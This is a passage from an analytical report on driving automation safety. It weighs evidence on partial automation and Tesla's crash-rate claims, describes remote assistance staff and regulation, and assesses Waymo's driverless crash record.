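A car with partial automation nearly always also has automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not the automation is on. If such cars crash less than older ones, the braking may account for the entire difference. The NTSB considers the benefits of collision warnings and automatic braking well established, and those of partial automation "more questionable".

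The most relevant test is Cicchino's 2024 study for IIHS, which the board's report summarises. It compared Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 that had partial automation with the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features. Both groups could warn the driver and brake by themselves, so any remaining difference in crash rates should come from the automation. The study also adjusted for headlights, because better-equipped versions of a model may have better lamps, which would otherwise make the automation seem to reduce crashes at night. After these adjustments, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature.

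This is the best evidence available on the question, but it could easily miss a real effect because the study compared cars that had the system, not miles driven with it on. If owners used the system for 10% of their driving and it halved their crash rate while on, their overall crash rate would fall by only 5%, which would be hard to detect. If it instead doubled their crash rate while on, the overall rate would rise by 10%, which might also go undetected. The result therefore counts against a large benefit for ordinary owners of those cars, but it does not show that the automation was harmless.

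The cars were also old and their systems simple. Some Tesla owners now use Full Self-Driving for nearly all their trips, so the results of a similar study of recent Teslas would be far less diluted by driving without the system. The study would need to compare subscribers' cars with otherwise identical cars whose owners don't subscribe, and to allow for the possibility that subscribers drive differently anyway.

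Automatic braking is becoming a better backup. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 miles an hour, including at night. Above that speed, the brakes must come on but need not prevent the crash. The NTSB calculated that if a car going 74 miles an hour began braking at the last point at which a car going 62 could still stop in time, it would hit the obstacle at about 39. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to under 1%. This protection does not depend on the driver watching the road, and it would also help people who never use partial automation.

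### What owners do with the system on

Crash investigations cover the worst outcomes, while studies of ordinary trips show how common the behaviour behind those crashes is. Most of these studies measure distraction rather than the danger it causes. IIHS found that people who borrowed a Tesla or a Volvo for a month did more things besides driving as they got used to the car or while the automation was on.

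In a 2024 survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, described in the NTSB report, owners of three makes of car said they were more likely to do something else while the partial automation system was driving, and thought it safer to do so then. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one make to 52% for another. All three systems required constant supervision, so the difference probably has more to do with how each system behaves and how its maker markets it. Owners who were more comfortable treating their cars this way also reported more distraction. Self-reports can be wrong in either direction, but people have little reason to exaggerate behaviour that could get them fined.

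In a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, which the board also cites, drivers did considerably more secondary tasks with a later generation of one carmaker's system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with the earlier generation. Koopman and Osyk had feared that people would supervise a system less well as it improved, and that pattern appeared here in real cars. This doesn't show that the newer system was more dangerous, because software that steers for longer may also require the driver to intervene less often.

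*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (Xiang, Zhang and Yan, 2025) reports the more alarming finding that two-thirds of drivers failed to recognise a risky situation before something went wrong. This figure deserves less weight because online participants, not the drivers themselves, made those judgements from short clips. The researchers had also searched video sites for clips of automation performing badly and discarded those in which it drove normally.

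### How Tesla counts miles per crash

Tesla is the only company with large totals for both miles and crashes. Its cars transmit the distance driven in each mode and a signal when a crash sets off an airbag or similar restraint. Tesla divides the miles driven with the system on by the number of such crashes, and compares the result with an estimate for all American drivers. On this basis, its finance chief has called a car using Full Self-Driving ten times safer than a human-driven one, and Musk has used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes.

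In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) draws on a Reuters investigation and makes four objections.

The most serious problem is a mismatch in what counts as a crash. Tesla counted airbag deployments in its own cars but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Airbags did not deploy in many towed cars, so this inflates the human crash rate. The government also publishes airbag figures, so the mismatch is easy to fix. The senators suspect that Tesla chose the less suitable figures deliberately.

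Critics also object that Tesla compares its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older. Tesla could largely avoid this problem by using the crash rate of its own customers when they drive without Autopilot, which it has long published.

The third objection is about drivers who take over just before a crash. Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. The shorter window probably has a modest effect on Tesla's crash count. In the crashes at emergency scenes, Autopilot typically switched off less than a second before impact, so a five-second rule would include them. But 12 of the 55 accidental switch-offs that NHTSA studied led to a crash five seconds or more later, and a strict five-second rule could miss those. The federal window includes some crashes that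 drivers caused after taking over. NHTSA chose 15 seconds for its latest request to Tesla. The company could settle the dispute by publishing results for all three windows.

Finally, Tesla doesn't receive data from every crash. A severe impact can destroy the car's antenna, or there may be no signal, so some of the worst crashes could be missing from Tesla's figures. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned about from its cars' data. It also noted that only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag deployment, which means that Tesla's figures leave out most ordinary crashes. This is acceptable if the human benchmark leaves them out as well.

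None of the four objections covers road mix, though it could matter as much as any of them and the senators want companies to report road type. Suppose that automation has no effect on crashes, and that cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on freeways and twice per million on city streets. If owners do 90% of their automated miles on freeways but only 40% of their manual ones, the crash rate per million miles is 0.65 with automation and 1.4 without, so automation appears to cut crashes by 54%. Full Self-Driving works on city streets, so the imbalance is probably smaller than it was for Autopilot. But owners can still switch it off in heavy rain or at an awkward junction, and the hardest miles are then counted as manual.

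Even if each of these biases is moderate, together they could account for most of the advantage, because they multiply. This table uses invented corrections to show the arithmetic.

| Correction, applied in turn | Tesla's crash rate as a share of the human rate | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None: the claim as made | 15% | 85% |
| Airbags go off in half of the crashes with a tow | 30% | 70% |
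| Newer cars have 30% fewer such crashes | 43% | 57% |
| Tesla's count should be 20% higher | 51% | 49% |
| Owners use the system where crash rates are 30% lower | 73% | 27% |

If Tesla's revised method has already corrected one of these faults, that row no longer applies and the advantage is larger. The advantage disappears if the true corrections are somewhat bigger. The published figures are compatible with a real benefit, but they fall far short of supporting the claim of "ten times safer".

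Tesla does not appear to have answered the senators publicly. In its safety report, though, it concedes the fourth point, that poor connectivity and damage to a car's communication systems can affect the data it captures. Its basic method is also defensible. An airbag either deploys or doesn't, so counting deployments requires no judgement about which crashes are serious, and a five-second window catches most last-moment takeovers.

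Even a flawless comparison would measure the combined safety of the software and the person supervising it. A figure such as "ten times safer" is therefore no reason for an owner to stop watching the road, because it partly reflects other people's supervision.

### Do owners do worse than hired operators?

Published crash rates are lower for owners than for hired operators, but the difference is weak evidence that owners do better. Waymo's supervised cars in Phoenix had two crashes that set off an airbag in 6.1 million miles, or one every three million. Tesla's figure for Full Self-Driving with a human present is one crash every 6.36 million miles. At Tesla's rate, Waymo's supervised cars would have had about one such crash on average over the same distance, and two or more about a quarter of the time by chance. The two records also differ in ways that this comparison doesn't adjust for.

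A fair comparison of car owners and hired operators would need the same software, roads, weather and definition of a crash, along with mileage for both groups. The software must match because a person supervising a car that seldom fails will appear safe even if they barely watch the road. No published record of owners matches a record of operators on all these conditions.

| Record | Software | Roads | Crashes counted | Mileage |
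|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's operators, 2019 | Waymo's | Phoenix streets with limits up to 45 mph | Every contact | 6.1 million |
| Tesla's monitors, to January 2026 | Modified Full Self-Driving | Austin | Nearly all, including minor ones | Estimated from paid trips |
| Tesla's owners, company figures | Many versions of Full Self-Driving | Wherever owners choose to use it | Airbag deployments | Company totals, not matched to the operators' streets |
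| Owners, federal crash reports | Many makers' | Any | Serious crashes that the maker hears about | None |

NHTSA is collecting some of the missing data. In July 2026 it asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked for the road type and software version for each crash, but only for crashes in poor visibility. It did not ask Tesla to divide the mileage by road type or software version, so it still will not be able to calculate, for example, a crash rate for owners using one version of the software on city streets. Much of Tesla's reply may also stay confidential.

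Tesla could itself compare hired drivers with owners by counting airbag deployments and miles for both groups each month, and it could publish the results. Its hired drivers in the Bay Area sit at the wheel, as owners do, and thousands of owners presumably use similar software on the same streets. The groups would still differ because owners can switch the system off when conditions look difficult, while hired drivers are there to keep the service running. Tesla could partly correct for that by comparing trips on the same roads at the same times of day.

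Until someone does this, the case that owners do worse than hired operators rests on how owners fail. Investigators have repeatedly found drivers who missed hazards that were in view for several seconds, in cars from two makers, including one with a camera watching the driver. An employer can prevent some of these failures. A supervisor should notice a drunk operator at the start of a night shift, and regular video review would probably expose one who spends much of the drive looking at a screen. Nobody can make these checks on the owner of a private car. Owners therefore probably do worse than well-managed operators, mainly because a minority are drunk, asleep or absorbed in a phone, but the size of the gap is unknown.

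Hiring someone to supervise an automated car makes little difference if the employer doesn't use its powers to supervise that person. Uber's operator in Tempe once looked down for 26.5 seconds, and nothing in the car reacted. Ford's BlueCruise would have alerted a car owner within eight seconds.

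## Removing the operator: remote staff and driverless records

Once a company takes the operator out of the car, nobody can brake for a hazard the software misses. The company therefore first needs evidence that the software seldom makes dangerous mistakes.

### Deciding to remove the operator

In California, a developer must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then at least 50,000 with nobody at the wheel before it can apply to run a commercial service. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

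Those distances are too short to show that a car is safe. Waymo estimated from simulations that its cars in Phoenix would have had about 7.5 contacts per million miles without their operators. A car with that rate has a 69% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a contact.

Developers must therefore also submit a safety case, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It covers areas including testing, cybersecurity, maintenance and remote staff. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, officials can consult outside experts when they review it. The term "unreasonable risk" leaves a lot to their judgement. Simulations of what would have happened if the operator had not taken over, like Waymo's for Phoenix, would be more direct evidence.

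Companies usually remove operators one city at a time. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon remove them in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with only employees as passengers at first. It was also starting to test its system in a new model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist aboard, although its other cars had already driven more than 270 million miles without one. The caution makes sense because a different vehicle can change what the sensors detect and how quickly the car brakes.

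A company can also put a person back in the cab. In spring 2025, Aurora began hauling freight in Texas with nobody on board. Within weeks it returned an observer to the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, which was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said that the observer would not drive and that its system didn't need one. In February 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) described an "active fleet of driverless trucks", but that phrase could also cover trucks with an observer who never drives.

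Keeping an operator has risks too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a January 2026 crash in Atlanta in which a safety driver for the shuttle company May Mobility fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel. The hand prevented the wheel from turning, and the car hit a fire hydrant.

### What remote staff do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Six replied that their staff advise the cars but do not drive them. The exception was Tesla. Waymo's and Motional's replies describe a request for help in similar terms:

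1. The car encounters something ambiguous, such as unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area. It stops if necessary and sends a request, sometimes with a proposed plan.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent. At Waymo, the agent must hold a certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras, then answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
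4. The car's software checks the advice against what the sensors detect at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent moves on to the next request. If advice can't solve the problem, the car stays put and the company may send someone to it.

Waymo says the exchange usually takes seconds and that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Some requests, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, have nothing to do with driving.

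None of the seven companies would disclose how often their cars need help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo also declined to give its ratio of agents to vehicles, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles.

The same figures put an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet drives about four million miles in that time. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, agents could attend to them for at most 4% of their driving time, which is too little to supervise every Waymo continuously. But the agents' hours come to nearly two minutes per trip, enough for several short requests, so the cars may still depend on help to complete many of their trips.

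The table compares what the companies told Markey. The delays are typical one-way figures, except Zoox's.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Shifts | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 7¾ hours | 100–140 |
| Motional | Nevada | Not given | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | Not given | 200 |
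| Tesla | Texas, California | 7½ hours of active work | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | About 9 hours | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Not given | 333 at worst |

Training also varies. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes classroom lessons, closed-course practice and supervised work. Waymo requires its agents to recertify every six months. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, which is more often than AVSC recommends for operators in test cars. Remote assistants probably suffer less from vigilance decrement than those operators, since a request alerts them when they need to pay attention. Fatigue could still impair their judgement late in a 12-hour shift.

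About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this unsafe because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local road rules and reserves collisions and other complex events for a team in the United States. That division of work is reasonable, but the quality of the training matters more than where an agent was licensed, and outsiders have little evidence about it. TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and, as with Argo AI's training course, confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice but not that agents give the right answers.

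### Delay, limited views and wrong advice

An extra tenth of a second of delay makes little difference to remote assistance, because the agent takes seconds to assess the scene and the software stays in control throughout. In remote driving, any delay adds to the stopping distance. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the remote driver and the braking command takes just as long to reach the car. At 10 miles an hour the car travels 2.2 metres in that half second, more than the 1.4 metres it needs for the emergency stop itself. At 45 miles an hour it travels 10 metres. The driver's reaction time adds further distance at either speed.

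Tesla's reply describes remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and they can't exceed 10. These speed limits reduce the damage from a mistake but don't prevent one. Teslas driven remotely have hit a fence and a barricade. A remote driver relies on cameras and can't lean over to look at a kerb or feel the car start to climb it.

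Wrong advice may be a bigger danger in remote assistance than late advice. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The companies all say their software would reject unsafe advice. Checking advice against sensor data can catch some errors, such as a suggested path with a cyclist in it. But software that requests help because it can't interpret a scene is poorly equipped to recognise a wrong interpretation.

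### Rules for remote staff

California's rules of April 2026 are much stricter for remote drivers than for remote assistants. Remote drivers must meet conditions like those for test drivers. Remote assistants need only a valid driving licence, plus training and certification for each type of request they handle. The company must record the jurisdiction that issued the licence, which suggests a foreign licence may qualify.

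The rules require a company to tell the DMV how it decides how many assistants to have available, but they do not set a ratio of assistants to vehicles. Assistants must be able to stop a car in its path and keep it there, and to move it when an emergency official tells them to. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. If officials close off an area in an emergency, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

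Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car that needs a safety operator or its owner to supervise it therefore doesn't qualify, however good its crash record. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

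The Act provides for a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and much of the detail on remote staff depends on further regulations.

### Waymo's driverless record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is more than five times the mileage in the IIHS study, which found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers. Waymo's human benchmark comes from police reports of crashes on the same types of road, excluding freeways. The company weights this benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

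| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (85–99%) |

The crash counts are derived from Waymo's published reductions. The ranges are calculated from those counts and understate the uncertainty because they treat the human rates as exact, when the choice of benchmark matters more here than chance. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS found only 2.40 police-reported crashes of any kind per million miles across the wider urban area. A higher benchmark is justified because Waymo's cars spend more time on dense streets, where people crash more, but it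 is hard to say how much higher.

A harsher test compares Waymo's 0.67 with IIHS's human rate of 1.49 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, even though its total includes alleged injuries that nobody reported to the police. There is little serious doubt that Waymo has an advantage, though its exact size is uncertain.

### Objections to the record

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collects the main objections from researchers. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan argues that comparing Waymo with human driving in general is unfair because Waymo drives mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Waymo's benchmark addresses much of this objection by leaving out freeways and adjusting for location, but it does not adjust for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages.

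Philip Koopman points out that Waymo's cars are empty for about half of their mileage in California. As in the IIHS data, this probably explains part of the reduction in injuries. The similar reduction in airbag deployments is harder to explain this way, because an airbag in the other car goes off whether or not the Waymo has anyone in it.

Koopman also wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major software updates, counting miles from zero again when they judge safety, since an update could make a safe car dangerous. Waymo now drives enough miles to make this practical for measuring injury crashes. At four million miles a week, it covers about 35 million miles in two months. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 130 injury crashes on Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo would have about 23 at its past rate. A large increase in Waymo's rate would therefore show up within weeks,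 although people would be hurt in the meantime.

Conclusions about deaths are already uncertain, and resetting the count would make them impossible. Waymo had been in two fatal crashes by 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that this was worse than the national average of about one death per 80 million miles. That comparison is too harsh, because a fatal crash often involves several vehicles and counts against Waymo even if its car played a minor part. IIHS puts the human rate, counted the same way, at 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, which would be 2.8 in 127 million miles.

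Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's total of three serious or fatal crashes suggests that two or three were fatal. If two were, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. The record is therefore encouraging but not yet conclusive, and Waymo's head of safety research, Trent Victor, has acknowledged that the company has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman estimates that doing so would take around two billion miles. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports another fatal crash involving a Waymo, in Dallas in August 2026, in which the Waymo again did not appear to be at fault.

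Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that a safety claim is incomplete without information about the humans helping the cars. She is right that Waymo's results depend on both its software and its remote staff. But remote staff take seconds to respond, so they can't brake for a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. They are more likely to have prevented crashes indirectly, for example by getting a car out of a place where others might hit it.

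### The crashes that remain

Understanding AI read Waymo's reports on 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
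| Mixed or unclear fault | 4 |

Waymo wrote the accounts and has reasons to describe its own driving favourably, but its crash statistics fit the same pattern. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. Its advantage was much smaller in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

In a rear-end crash between two cars, one driver hits the other, so human drivers would have been hit in about half of those 169 crashes, or 85. If Waymo's cars were the ones hit in nearly all of their 88 crashes, as in Understanding AI's review, they get hit from behind about as often as human drivers do but almost never hit the car in front. An operator would prevent few crashes in which the car is hit from behind, as Waymo's own operators found in Phoenix.

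Only one of the 78 involved a moving Waymo hitting someone where the company might share the blame. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before hitting a child near a school at drop-off time. Waymo says a human driver would have hit the child faster. That may be true of someone driving at the same speed, but a careful driver might have slowed earlier on seeing the school traffic.

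### Failures that a person aboard might have limited

Waymo's other possible mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp. Other drivers steered around it for over two minutes before an SUV doing the same collided with a pickup truck. The truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

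A person at the wheel could have driven on to the next exit. Waymo has since told Markey about a tool that lets remote staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. It would not have helped here, because that stretch of road had no shoulder.

Moving can also be the wrong response. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, but she ended up underneath it. It then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. An operator might not have avoided hitting her, but would very probably have known that someone was under the car and kept it still. Remote staff would have had little chance to intervene, because a car at 5 miles an hour covers 20 feet in under three seconds.

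California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and GM closed the company in December 2024. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have responded by making its cars more reluctant to move after a crash. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car. A person aboard could have asked him what had happened and rolled the car off. The Cruise car needed to stay still and the Waymo needed to move, and choosing correctly in either case depended on knowing who was under the car and where.

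Remote staff are least effective when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. If 1,000 cars requested help at the same time and each request took 30 seconds, Waymo's 70 agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all, even if every agent could handle every request. Cars with their own operators on board would not have to wait.

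A fault in a company's own systems can stop a fleet as well. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in the road, some of them on freeways, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026). Several crashes seemed to follow, but China publishes no crash data, so the full consequences are unknown. Crash rates per mile also understate the harm from mass stoppages because they don't count delays, such as an ambulance stuck behind stationary cars.

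### What a driverless record implies about supervision

Waymo's record shows that, on the streets where it operates and with its software, a car can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers without an operator watching the road. An operator might still prevent some of the remaining crashes and could clear a blocked junction quickly, but could also take over when they shouldn't or fall asleep at the wheel.

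The record provides very little evidence about systems that still need supervision, because their crash rates already include the effect of the supervisor's work. Even the less attentive supervisor in the earlier example missed only one failure in 50, so removing that person would make unmitigated failures 50 times as common.

Tesla's figure for supervised Full Self-Driving, one airbag deployment every 6.36 million miles, isn't a driverless record. It depends on owners catching mistakes, and nobody has published how many they catch. With nobody at the wheel, Waymo cars' own airbags went off about once every 20 million miles in the four cities with data. Waymo's cars drive on slower streets, so the two figures aren't a fair comparison of the companies' software.

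Remote staff can't fill that gap for private cars. Waymo's agents can look after 43 vehicles each because the software drives safely while it waits for advice and can stop by itself if none arrives. A Level 2 owner has to catch the failures that the software doesn't detect, so the software would never request help with them.
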